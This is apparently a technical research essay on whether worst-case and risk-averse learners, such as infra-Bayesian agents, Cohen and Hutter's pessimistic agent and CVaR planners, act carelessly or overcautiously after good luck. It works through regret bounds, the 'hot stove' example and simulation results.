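At γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a life of about 100 turns, this bound is 0.67. It falls to about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999 and about 0.002 at γ = 0.99999.

If b is 0.99 or more, Murphy may be able to produce the pattern, but he has no reason to. With an alternating sequence, the agent loses 5 per turn on average, and the flaw raises that to 6. If Murphy instead shows 1 as often as he can, the agent loses at least 9.9 per turn on average.

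The policy therefore has low regret against every law of this kind, yet it plays the worse action forever in an alternating environment. This calculation assumes that each law limits Murphy in the same way after X as after Y, which matters for Kosoy's first reply.

### How a partial law restores protection

A larger class of laws would include one that predicts the alternating sequence exactly. Under that law Murphy has to alternate anyway, so the flaw would add 1 per turn to the agent's regret, and a good learner couldn't have that flaw. But there will always be some sequence that no law in the class predicts.

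Matolcsi uses the square-free numbers, which are the whole numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1. The environment shows 1 on turns 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on, and 0 on turns such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. No machine with finitely many states produces this sequence for long. About 60.8 percent of whole numbers are square-free, so the agent loses about 6.08 per turn on average from the observations. A flawed policy that plays Y throughout the sequence loses 7.08 per turn.

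The agent doesn't need a law that describes the whole sequence. Suppose its class contains the law that the observation is 0 on every turn divisible by 4 or 9, which leaves Murphy free on the other two thirds of the turns. He can then inflict a loss of 6.67 per turn on an agent that always plays X. To trigger the flaw, he must also show 0 on turns such as 25 and 49, where the law doesn't force him to. This reduces the loss he inflicts by about 0.59 per turn, but the flaw then adds 1. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of about 0.41 against this law, so a good learner can't have the flaw.

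The table compares Murphy's two options for several laws. The agent is protected only if the second number is larger than the first.

| Sequence that triggers the flaw | What the law requires | Loss if Murphy shows 1 whenever he can | Loss if Murphy produces the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Square-free | Nothing | 10 | 7.08 |
| Square-free | 0 on multiples of 4 | 7.5 | 7.08 |
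| Square-free | 0 on multiples of 4 and 9 | 6.67 | 7.08 |

As the third row shows, a law can be true and useful but still not be enough. The deciding factor is how much good luck the law leaves unexplained. With the multiples of 4 alone, the environment is 1.42 per turn more favorable than the law requires, which is more than the 1 that Murphy gains from the flaw. Adding the multiples of 9 reduces the unexplained good luck to 0.59.

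This improves on ordinary learning theory, which gives no protection here to an agent whose hypotheses are all finite-state machines. Matolcsi describes it as the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning. A fairly small class of laws might fit inside an agent and still come close enough to every environment the agent is likely to meet.

### Good luck that no law explains

The hot stove story illustrates the same comparison. The agent has learned that the stove always burns. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which fits its assumption that Murphy controls everything its laws leave open. Then the rain stops. The agent concludes that Murphy has made a small sacrifice to lure it to the stove, and it stays away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. Sunshine and a coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburned hand, so Murphy would never give up that much to cause one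 burn. The agent has no plan for this situation, and it celebrates by touching the stove.

Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair because it requires good luck that no law in the agent's class explains. If a law explains most of the luck, the agent treats the rest as a trick and doesn't touch the stove. Low regret also limits the damage, because over its life the agent can waste little more than it gained from the unexplained luck. One coin is therefore not enough to make it keep burning itself for the rest of its life.

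An obvious remedy is to give the agent laws about luck in general. Under one such law, the stove always burns and all other events together cause the agent an average loss of at most c per turn. If the agent had a law like this for each of many values of c, then in a mild world it would conclude that something restrains Murphy, without having to know what.

Matolcsi considers this the best idea he has heard but doubts that it works, because the law must specify the period over which to take the average. For example, a law might require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. An environment whose good and bad stretches keep getting longer will eventually break any law with a fixed period, even if half of all its observations are good, and the agent will then face its original problem again.

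The other choice, averaging over the agent's whole life, would make the law depend on γ, since γ determines how long the life is. But the definition of learning keeps each law fixed while γ approaches 1, so that any agent with a long enough life has time to test the law.

Matolcsi gives the example of a law under which the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. At γ = 0.9999, the agent lives for about 10,000 turns and would have to burn itself 5,000 times to test the law. That would waste half its life if the law is false, but an agent that never tries misses out on the gold if the law is true. A law under which the gold came after exactly 10,000 burns, whatever the value of γ, would not cause this problem, because the test would take up a share of the agent's life that goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

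Matolcsi also asks whether a stricter standard than low regret would help, such as giving each law a prior probability and choosing the policy with the lowest average loss. This sometimes works for ordinary hypotheses. If the agent is certain that its actions don't affect the observations, and at least one hypothesis gives every sequence some chance, then the best policy never takes an action that is worse than another whatever happens, because every situation carries some weight, as in games with trembles.

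The protection can disappear once the agent allows that its actions might matter. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise that playing Y until turn 1,000 will bring a thousand turns of 0. At turn 1,000, the promise fails and a new one appears for turn 10,000. An agent will comply repeatedly if it has an unfortunate prior, in which almost every hypothesis that predicts the Morse code also predicts that the promises will be kept. In the version for ordinary learners, the agent believes each promise with probability one half and expects to gain 10 at ten times the current turn for each 1 it sacrifices now. It stops complying only after about 18 percent of its expected life. Matolcsi thinks that an infra-Bayesian agent could fall for the same trick, although a more natural prior that favors simple laws might prevent it.

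The post ends with doubts that anyone can describe a class of laws rich enough to explain most good luck and still realistic for an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy considers such a prior a natural assumption. The bounded Solomonoff prior, which favors hypotheses with short programs and limits how much computation they may use, almost qualifies. In Kosoy's view, it fails only because P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Kosoy adds that simple deep learning algorithms already do well across many fields, which suggests that there is a mathematical reason for their success, probably such a prior. An agent could also consider far more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do.

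### Is the agent exploring?

Kosoy first replied to the stove story itself by arguing that it misdescribes the agent's motive. On this account, the agent is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, not celebrating, and no agent can learn without such tests. The word "stove" makes the behavior look foolish in advance. People who mixed chemicals may have looked just as foolish to their neighbors, but their work led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics.

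Matolcsi answered that the story begins after this stage, when the agent has already burned its hand so many times that it would normally stay away from the stove for good. Then the weather improves, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to stay away. He granted that this might be unavoidable, but he thought it odd, and different from the burns that any agent must risk to learn.

The alternating example supports Matolcsi here, although it needs a small repair. The flawed policy never tries X while the pattern lasts, and under some laws this is a mistake. One such law limits the probability of observation 1 to one half after X but leaves Murphy free after Y. Murphy can then produce the alternating sequence and inflict a loss of 6 per turn, whereas an agent that always played X would lose at most 5. So a class that contains this law rules out the original policy because the policy fails to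 explore.

But suppose the policy first spends 200 turns trying both actions in random order. It switches to Y only if the observations have alternated perfectly the whole time, and it returns to sound learning as soon as the pattern breaks. Perfect alternation requires about 50 of the 1s to come on turns when the agent played X. Under the law just described, the chance of that is roughly 1 in 2^50, or one in a quadrillion, so Murphy can almost never trigger the flaw. The repaired policy has low regret against every infra-bandit law. Yet in an alternating environment, it finishes exploring with plenty of evidence that Y does no good, and then plays Y forever.

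### What natural algorithms would do

In a second reply, Kosoy conceded the main point, that a low regret bound does not imply that the agent will leave the stove alone. But Kosoy did not expect a natural algorithm with such a bound to touch it. Such an algorithm would occasionally pick a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made touching worthwhile.

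Matolcsi had raised a similar doubt in the post, where he calls the flaw somewhat contrived and asks why any agent would have it. He wanted to find out what theorists can prove, and a single bad policy with low regret is enough to show that the guarantee is missing. Predicting that an agent will actually be careless would also require showing that some realistic way of building or training agents produces such policies, and no one attempts this in the post or the comments.

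The simple learner for infra-bandits described above does not have this flaw. In the alternating environment, if it explores at random times, its average loss approaches 5 for X and 6 for Y, so it settles on X.

Kosoy's own model of a natural algorithm was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a method for ordinary bandits that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) later described in detail. UCB adds a bonus to each action's average reward and plays the action with the highest total. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a run of N rounds, the bonus for an action tried t times is 2√(ln N / t), so rarely tried actions get a large bonus. If this optimism is justified, the agent does well. Otherwise, it learns from the result and the bonus shrinks.

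Suppose touching the stove lowers the expected reward by 1 and the run lasts 10,000 rounds. After 10 touches the bonus is still 1.9, but after 37 it has fallen to 1 and no longer makes up for the burn. A regret bound quoted in the thesis implies that the agent touches the stove at most about 300 times per run on average. The bonus depends on how often the agent has tried the action, so a coin in the pocket doesn't increase it.

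The thesis also develops a version of UCB for the infra-Bayesian setting and proves a regret bound for it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) adds algorithms that run in a reasonable time for a restricted class of problems. It also proves that several small extensions of this class are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms of this kind may not exist for much broader classes.

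In the simpler of their methods, the learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes the true hypothesis allows for each action. It plays one action for a block of rounds, and if the average outcome falls outside the guess, it enlarges the guess to include that outcome. For the next block, it chooses an action it has no guess for yet. If it has a guess for every action, it chooses the one whose worst guessed outcome is best. Because the guess only grows, an action's worst guessed outcome can get worse but not better. A pleasant surprise therefore can't make touching the stove look better, although it can change the ranking by making other actions look worse.

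The regret bound alone would allow a much wider range of behavior, because Kosoy and Pathak compare the learner's total reward only with what an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner behaves well because of how its algorithm works, and the theorem doesn't require it to.

These algorithms offer some support for Kosoy's expectation, but only for bandits, where every round starts afresh. In an environment whose state carries over between rounds, the agent would follow a whole policy that is optimal for its chosen hypothesis, including what to do after a windfall. Several policies may be equally optimal, and some may touch the stove. Nobody in the exchange tested this by running an agent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, have since built the first working infra-Bayesian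 agents, though only for problems without changing states.

### Robustly optimal policies

Kosoy had anticipated the problem of ties and made the prediction only for agents that follow a "reasonable" optimal policy. To define "reasonable", Kosoy borrowed the idea of trembles from game theory. A policy is *robustly optimal* for a law if it is the limit of optimal policies for noisy versions of that law as the noise shrinks to zero.

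Kosoy then looked for a requirement stricter than low regret that would rule out touching the stove. Kosoy first proposed that the agent's behavior should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, or for a law close to it, and conjectured that an agent would meet this requirement wherever possible by choosing a policy that is robustly optimal for its prior as a whole.

In a further comment, Kosoy withdrew the proposal, writing that "this desideratum makes no sense", because several laws can be true at once. For example, if every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, the less detailed law that every fourth observation is 0 is also true. The best policy for the more detailed law is generally not the best for the less detailed one, so the agent can't converge to both. A weaker requirement is that the agent converge to a robustly optimal policy for some law at least as detailed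 as the true one, but Kosoy gave an example in which this fails to exclude carelessness.

The example has two observations, p with a loss of 0 and q with a loss of 1. It also has two actions, a with a loss of 0 and b, a small hot stove, with a loss of 0.1. One policy always plays a. The other plays b after seeing the good observation p and plays a otherwise.

Suppose first that the law places no limits on Murphy. He shows q on every turn, so both policies lose 1 per turn and tie. If noise forces observation p on 1 percent of turns, the policy that always plays a loses 0.99 per turn on average, and the other loses 0.991 because it loses 0.1 after each p. The noise therefore breaks the tie in favor of the sensible policy, as trembles do in game theory.

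But some more detailed laws reverse the result. Suppose that playing b right after p always brings p again, and that Murphy can otherwise choose freely. With the same noise, the policy that always plays a still loses 0.99 per turn. Under the other policy, the agent waits for its first lucky p, then keeps getting p by playing b, and loses 0.1 per turn from then on.

| Law | Long-run loss, always a | Long-run loss, b after p |
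|---|---|---|
| No limits on Murphy | 1 | 1 |
| No limits, p forced on 1 percent of turns | 0.99 | 0.991 |
| b after p brings p again, p forced on 1 percent of turns | 0.99 | 0.1 |

Playing b after good luck is therefore robustly optimal for a law more detailed than "no limits on Murphy". An agent that does this meets the weaker requirement even if b's only effect in its actual environment is a loss of 0.1.

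One possible solution is to start from a law under which the observations never depend on what the agent does. Always playing a is then the only robustly optimal policy, both for this law and for every more detailed one. But to write such a law in the formalism, Kosoy would have to keep Murphy from seeing some of what happens. Kosoy suspected that the approach works only if the agent can also make random choices that Murphy can't foresee.

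That would destroy, or at least complicate, the theory's handling of *Newcomb's problem*, which is one of its attractions. In this problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone, so it matters that the environment can foresee the agent's choice. Kosoy also raised the possibility that advanced agents should be *superrational*, meaning that they choose as though similar agents will make the same choice. Such an agent may have good reason to take an action that looks worse in every case, and designers should not forbid the action if so.

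Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never fully learn that the stove always burns. If its set of hypotheses is rich enough, there is always some way touching the stove might help. The agent could stop testing only if it had a perfect model of its environment, in which case it would never be pleasantly surprised.

The need to explore justifies an occasional burn, perhaps even one prompted by the coin, since an agent might reasonably wonder whether stoves behave differently on lucky days. But a few touches would be enough to find out. Exploration doesn't justify the policy in the alternating example, which plays the worse action on every turn for as long as its luck lasts.

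## Whether worst-case learners become less cautious after good news

An agent that avoids careless acts may still be too cautious. If it plans for the worst environment in a set, good results can make it bolder only by removing the harshest environments from the set or reducing their influence. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from Aryal and colleagues, who built infra-Bayesian agents and ran some of their tests in environments much milder than the worst case.

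### What the agent does with branches that did not happen

The agent stores its beliefs as a finite set of *affine measures*. Each consists of a probability distribution over histories, a scale and an offset. To value a policy under an affine measure, the agent multiplies the policy's expected return by the scale and adds the offset. It then ranks policies by their lowest value across the set.

After an observation, an ordinary Bayesian learner discards the branches that did not happen. For each affine measure, the infra-Bayesian agent instead calculates how much those branches would have contributed to the expected return and adds that amount to the offset.

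Suppose the agent might be in a mild world or a harsh one and assigns no probabilities to the two. A windfall comes with probability 0.9 in the mild world and 0.1 in the harsh one. Without the windfall, the run ends with a return of 0.5 in either world. After the windfall, the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a gamble whose expected return is 0.9 in the mild world and 0.1 in the harsh one.

After the windfall, the mild world has a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the harsh world has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

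| Choice after the windfall | Value in mild world | Value in harsh world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.41 | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gamble | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.86 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.46 | 0.46 |

The agent gambles. If it had discarded the other branch and updated each world separately, it would have taken the sure amount, because its worst case is 0.4 and the gamble's is 0.1. Carrying the other branch's value forward makes the agent bolder here because the windfall was unlikely in the harsh world, so a bad gamble afterward reduces that world's total only slightly.

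Before the windfall, when choosing a plan for the whole run, the agent would have calculated the same numbers as those in the table. The update is designed to have this property, called *dynamic consistency*, so that the agent has no reason to abandon its plan partway through.

The last step rescales the values so that a continuation worth 0 again has a worst case of 0 and a continuation worth 1 has a worst case of 1. In the example, the agent subtracts 0.05 and divides by 0.5, which gives worst cases of 0.72 for the sure amount and 0.82 for the gamble. Their order stays the same.

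So good news can reduce the influence of a harsh hypothesis without removing it from the set. But the effect depends on how well the agent would have done without the windfall. If that other branch had been worth 0 instead of 0.5, both offsets would be 0, and the worst cases would be 0.04 for the sure amount and 0.01 for the gamble, so the agent would take the sure amount after the same windfall. It switches to the gamble only if the other branch is worth more than about 0.44.

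When the set contains a single affine measure, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four bandit problems, and their agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

### Arms with known limits

In the first experiment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or 0. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these limits before every round. The agent knows the limits from the start.

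The second arm has the better worst case, so the agent always pulls it, however much the first arm returns. If the first arm returned 0.7 and the second 0.4 on every round, the agent would forgo 0.3 per round forever.

Aryal and colleagues call this the correct behavior under Knightian uncertainty. The mechanism could make the first arm look attractive, then lower its payout as soon as the agent switches. Past rounds don't limit what can happen in the next one, so on this view good results give the agent no reason to change its behavior.

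The defense is sound for a single choice, but over many rounds the agent can do better. Some learning methods for hostile environments guarantee an average reward close to that of the best single arm in hindsight. Kosoy and Pathak note that this approach can work when there are few policies to compare, and here there are only two. The second arm always yields at least 0.4 on average, so such a learner would also average at least 0.4, minus a shortfall that shrinks as the run gets longer. If the first arm kept yielding 0.7, the learner's average would approach 0.7. An agent that insists on the full 0.4 from the first round misses this gain because it never switches.

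The comparison with Bayesian agents is also narrow, because each Bayesian agent in this experiment was certain of one extreme combination of payout probabilities. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent that considered all allowed combinations equally likely would choose the second arm too.

### The trap bandit

In the second experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The reported losses fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm.

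The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward but none to whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. The table shows results for agents that always choose the arm with the highest current value. Regret here is calculated from expected rewards, so it doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happens on a given pull.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
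|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.60 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.60 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.60 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.60 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.40 | 4.80 |

When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.60, compared with 0.40 for the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it 99 times out of 100.

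When nearly all worlds are risky, the same caution helps. A Bayesian agent with the right expectations does as well as the cautious learner, but one that wrongly expects safety has a median regret more than 60 times as high. Choosing actions by sampling from its beliefs, a common way to explore, lowers the misinformed agent's median regret only slightly, to 595.20.

A high reward makes the infra-Bayesian agent more cautious in this experiment. If its first pull gives a reward of 1, the probability that it pulled the better arm rises from 50 to 70 percent. In a risky world the better arm is the trap, so the expected reward of the arm it pulled falls from −4.5 to about −6.4, while that of the other arm rises to about −2.6. An agent that plans for the risky world therefore switches to the other arm.

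After that, its good results can't reassure it. The worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it provides no evidence about the danger. A payout on the better arm provides none either, because that arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 in both kinds of world. Evidence for safety comes only from the absence of catastrophes, and at 1 percent per pull it builds up slowly.

If r is the probability that the world is risky, the better arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r, which exceeds the other arm's 0.3 only when r is below 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that started with r at 50 percent would need roughly 300 pulls of the better arm without a catastrophe to bring r below that level, about three times the length of a run. The Bayesian agent in the last row of the table was bold because it started with r at 1 percent.

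The infra-Bayesian agent's 39.60 therefore doesn't clearly show excess caution, because nothing the agent observed had made the danger unlikely. The researchers knew that 99 percent of worlds were safe and gave the Bayesian agent this information as its prior. A Bayesian agent that wrongly expected 99 percent of worlds to be risky would probably have lost about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent, but the experiment didn't include one.

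Toy simulations like these can show whether an update rule works as intended and how much it reduces performance in a given problem, but not how an agent behaves in a lucky state that lasts, because every round offers the same two arms whatever happened before. In the trap bandit, the true world was also among the agent's hypotheses, so one of them could always explain its good luck. The agents also compared a short list of policies using their exact values, whereas a large neural network would have to estimate those values, with errors that these experiments leave out.

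### Learning how hostile the environment is

The agent with the two known intervals never becomes less cautious because its Knightian uncertainty is fixed. It already knows the limits on what the environment can do, and it can learn nothing more. Good results can matter more if the agent must also learn those limits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies uncertainty about the limits.

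Each model in the learner's class constrains the environment only partly, as an infra-Bayesian law does, so several models can be true at once. A learner with low regret against all of them must earn, on average, about as much as the most favorable true model guarantees.

In the interval experiment, suppose the class also contains the model that the first arm always pays with a probability of at least 0.6. If the arm pays with probability 0.7 on every round, this model is true and guarantees 0.6. A low-regret learner could then no longer keep choosing a second arm that pays 0.4, because it has to match the better guarantee even though the harsher model, with its lower limit of 0.3, is still true.

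If the first arm's payout collapses after the learner switches, the favorable model is false. But the original limits still hold, and because the learner has low regret against them, its average for the whole run can't fall far below 0.4. Switching can cause a loss, but only a small one relative to a long run.

Appel and Kosoy also give an algorithm with an explicit response to results that beat its forecasts. It makes forecasts through an imaginary betting market, in which each model has a bettor whose wealth determines its influence. One additional bettor, the pessimist, pulls the forecasts toward low rewards. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the pessimist's wealth by

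1 + ε × (forecast reward − actual reward),

where ε is a small number that depends on the length of the run.

For a run of 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.008. If the forecast is 0.5 and the reward is 0.8, the pessimist loses about 0.25 percent of its wealth. Over a hundred such rounds, it would lose about 22 percent if the forecast never changed. It regains wealth when rewards fall below the forecast. The pessimist's role is to keep forecasts from exceeding actual rewards. As a side effect, a long series of rewards above the forecast gradually weakens its downward pull on forecasts.

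Comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight would be a stricter standard. It works for two arms, but Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that in some problems with changing states, regret measured this way grows exponentially with episode length. Their own algorithm covers such problems, but it is not computationally efficient, and they report no experiments with it.

By contrast, the faster learner of Kosoy and Pathak starts with a very narrow guess about the environment and only widens it. This makes the learner bold at first, so it has little caution for good news to remove. If the environment never uses some of its options, the learner never finds out about them and doesn't need to.

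### Dropping unlikely world-models

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can stop considering a harsh hypothesis. It keeps just enough of the most probable world-models for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, and plans for the worst of them, so a model that becomes improbable enough drops out of the set.

If the mild and harsh worlds from the earlier example start with equal probabilities and β is 95 percent, one windfall raises the mild world's probability to 90 percent. This is below β, so the agent still plans for the harsh world. A second windfall raises the probability to nearly 99 percent, and the agent now plans for the mild world alone. Under this rule, caution can disappear all at once, whereas in the infra-Bayesian update the harsh world loses influence but stays in the set.

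The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It then calculates the return the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this return exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

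Favorable evidence can therefore make the agent defer less often. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the sampled mentor would get 0.7. If the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, it defers with probability 0.2. If good results raise its worst-case value to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.05. But the same evidence can raise the return expected from the mentor, and then the agent may defer as often as before.

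Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of deferring to its mentor eventually falls to zero and that its policy comes to do at least as well as the mentor's. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Both proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, so they don't cover good luck that none of those models can explain.

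The remaining caution is about unprecedented actions. Suppose the agent has never pressed a certain button, and one of its models matches the true world exactly until someone presses that button, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so good luck does not change their relative probability.

If the true world started out ten times as probable as this disastrous copy, and the probability of all other models has fallen to nearly zero, the agent will assign about 91 percent to the true world and 9 percent to the copy. With β at 95 percent, the copy stays in the set and the agent never presses the button of its own accord. With β at 90 percent, the copy drops out of the set.

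This is the basis of the main safety theorem. For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of the disastrous copy relative to it. If both are 0.1, a β of 99.9 percent gives a guarantee of at least 90 percent. At 95 percent, the formula gives a negative number and so no guarantee at all.

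The mentor can remove this fear by pressing the button. Real rewards in the model are always above zero, so the first reward after the press rules out the disastrous copy. The agent thus becomes less cautious about an action when it sees that action turn out well, while good outcomes elsewhere make no difference. Whether the agent is too cautious depends on what the button does, and the agent lacks the evidence to tell.

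The agent is an idealization, and planning over its full range of world-models would take far more computation than is practical. Agents that learn from a fixed dataset face a similar difficulty with untried actions, but they have no mentor to demonstrate those actions.

### When good news is surprising

Economists have studied an agent whose caution depends on how well its models explain what it sees. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes a decision maker who has several models of how actions lead to outcomes and worries that all of them are wrong. For each model q, the agent values an action at

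the minimum over distributions p of [expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × R(p, q)],

where R, the relative entropy, measures how far p is from q. It then averages over the models according to its beliefs. The number λ is its concern about being wrong. When λ is close to zero, distributions that differ from the model carry a huge penalty, so the agent simply trusts its models. When λ is large, it considers almost anything that the models allow.

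For a bet that pays 10 or nothing with even odds, a λ of 0.01 gives a value of about 4.9, close to the average of 5. A λ of 0.1 gives 3.8, and a λ of 1 gives 0.7.

Lanzani makes λ depend on experience. The agent calculates how many times more probable the observations are under the best description in a much wider class than under its own best model. λ is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of rounds and by a constant c. If one of the agent's models fits the record well, λ falls toward zero.

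The formula measures how well the agent's models fit the record, not whether the outcomes were good. Suppose the agent's only model gives the bet even odds, and set c to 1. After a long record in which the bet paid off 80 percent of the time, λ is about 0.19, and the agent values the bet at 2.9 instead of 5. If the bet had paid off only 20 percent of the time, λ and the value would be the same. The good record has therefore made the agent more cautious about a bet that has been earning an average of 8 per round.

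The result changes if the agent has better models. If one model gives the bet an 80 percent chance, the agent soon trusts that model, its concern disappears, and it values the bet at 8. If its models give 50 and 60 percent, it moves toward 60 percent, which by itself would raise the value from 5.5 to 6. But the 60 percent model still fits poorly, and the remaining concern lowers the value to about 4.9. So good news makes this agent bolder if one of its models fits the news well, and may make it more cautious otherwise.

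How fast the agent loses trust also matters. Lanzani proves that if the agent divides by the number of rounds, with a suitable c, its long-run average payoff is never much below what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and its caution lowers its payoff only slightly when one of its models is nearly right. No rule that is always much stricter or much more lenient has both properties in every problem.

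An overly strict agent might divide by the square root of the number of rounds instead. If its models never fit, its concern grows without limit. In the example with only the even-odds model, λ would reach about 19 after 10,000 rounds, and the agent would value the bet at 0.04 even though the bet had paid off 80 percent of the time.

Caution can also rise and fall in cycles. In one application, a central bank chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy, and its models leave out the extra variability in inflation that the aggressive policy causes. Under the conservative policy the models fit well, so the bank's concern about them falls until it tries the aggressive policy. The models then fit poorly, its concern rises, and it returns to the conservative policy. When c is small enough, neither policy can last. The bank becomes less cautious after periods that go as expected,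 even if they aren't especially good.

These results are about a mathematical model whose agent looks only one round ahead. An agent that uses the same rule to plan further ahead can change its mind partway through a plan, a problem the infra-Bayesian update is designed to avoid.

The agent has a single λ for all its actions, so an unexplained windfall in one area makes it more cautious everywhere. Such a windfall also removes the infra-Bayesian agent's protection in the hot stove argument. Lanzani's agent would still leave the stove alone if its models implied that touching it only lowered every payoff by 1, because it would then value touching the stove exactly 1 less than not touching it at any level of concern.

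## Training experiments that learn mainly from bad outcomes

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has no explicit hypotheses to revise, so its behavior after good luck depends on which training runs its learning rule uses. A rule designed to prevent bad outcomes may use very few of the runs that went well. Researchers have studied this in agents that maximize CVaR and in agents that train against an adversary.

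### The threshold inside CVaR

The role of good runs is easier to see in an equivalent definition of CVaR that Keramati and colleagues use. If a is the fraction of worst runs that counts, CVaR is the highest value that the following expression reaches for any number b:

b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / a.

Here R is a run's return and E is the average over all runs. The run's shortfall, max(b − R, 0), is how far its return falls below b, or zero if it doesn't.

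The effect of raising b slightly shows why this equals the average over the worst runs. The first term grows by the amount b is raised. The shortfall grows by the same amount in every run that ends below b, so the second term grows by that amount times the share of such runs, divided by a. Raising b therefore increases the difference between the two terms until a fraction a of the runs end below b. At that point the runs below b are the worst runs, and the second term is their average shortfall. Subtracting it from b gives their average return.

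A run that ends above b contributes nothing to the second term. Once an agent's return is certain to stay above b, further gains or small losses don't change its CVaR.

Suppose again that the agent by the stove has an even chance of the windfall, and let a be 0.1. Both "never touch" and "touch only after the windfall" return 0 in half of all runs. Under either policy, raising b from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the first term and 0.5/0.1 = 5 to the second, so the best b is 0 and both policies have a CVaR of 0. Their means, 5 and 4.5, don't affect the CVaR. After the windfall, the agent could burn its hand ten times without lowering its CVaR.

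*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) shows that such ties can also make an agent too cautious. It examines a standard planning method with an imagined adversary, who may multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/a. The adversary makes bad luck more likely, which leaves some lucky histories with a probability of zero. The method does not limit the adversary after those histories, so it plans for the worst possible outcome, however improbable. An agent that has just been lucky therefore becomes more cautious than it was at the start.

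This extra caution doesn't improve the CVaR, because any continuation that keeps the return at or above b gives the same CVaR. Rigter and colleagues instead choose the continuation with the best mean. In terms of returns, their rule allows an action after a lucky history if the reward collected so far, plus the lowest total reward that can follow, is at least b.

They compared the methods in a betting game. The player starts with 5 units of money and can stake up to 5 in each of ten rounds. A stake wins an equal amount with probability 0.7, wins ten times as much with probability 0.05, and is lost otherwise, for an average gain of 0.95 per unit staked. The table shows the money left at the end, with a = 0.2.

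| Planning method | Average over the worst fifth of runs | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR | 8.0 | 17.1 |
| CVaR first, then the mean | 8.1 | 24.4 |
| Mean only | 2.6 | 41.7 |

A jackpot usually guarantees that the player will finish above the threshold. The standard agent then stops betting, while the agent that breaks ties by the mean bets aggressively. This is one of the few direct observations of cautious agents in lucky states. The standard agent is clearly too cautious here, because the odds are known and favorable and the jackpot has already ruled out the bad outcome the agent was guarding against.

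The size of the loss depends on the task and the level of caution. At a = 0.02, neither CVaR method ever bets, so the tie-break makes no difference. In a stock-keeping task at the same level, the tie-break raised average profit from 114 to 150, while the average over the worst 2 percent of runs stayed at about 13. In a task based on Los Angeles traffic data, it shortened the average journey only from 167 to 164 minutes.

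These agents plan with known probabilities, but even then the standard calculation has limits. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which no single policy that acts on the current risk level is optimal for every starting risk level.

### Blindness to success

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them from sample runs. The usual method, CVaR policy gradient, plays a batch of runs and keeps only the worst fraction a. It then makes the actions in each kept run less likely, in proportion to how far the run's return fell below the batch's threshold. With 400 runs and a = 0.05, it learns from at most 20.

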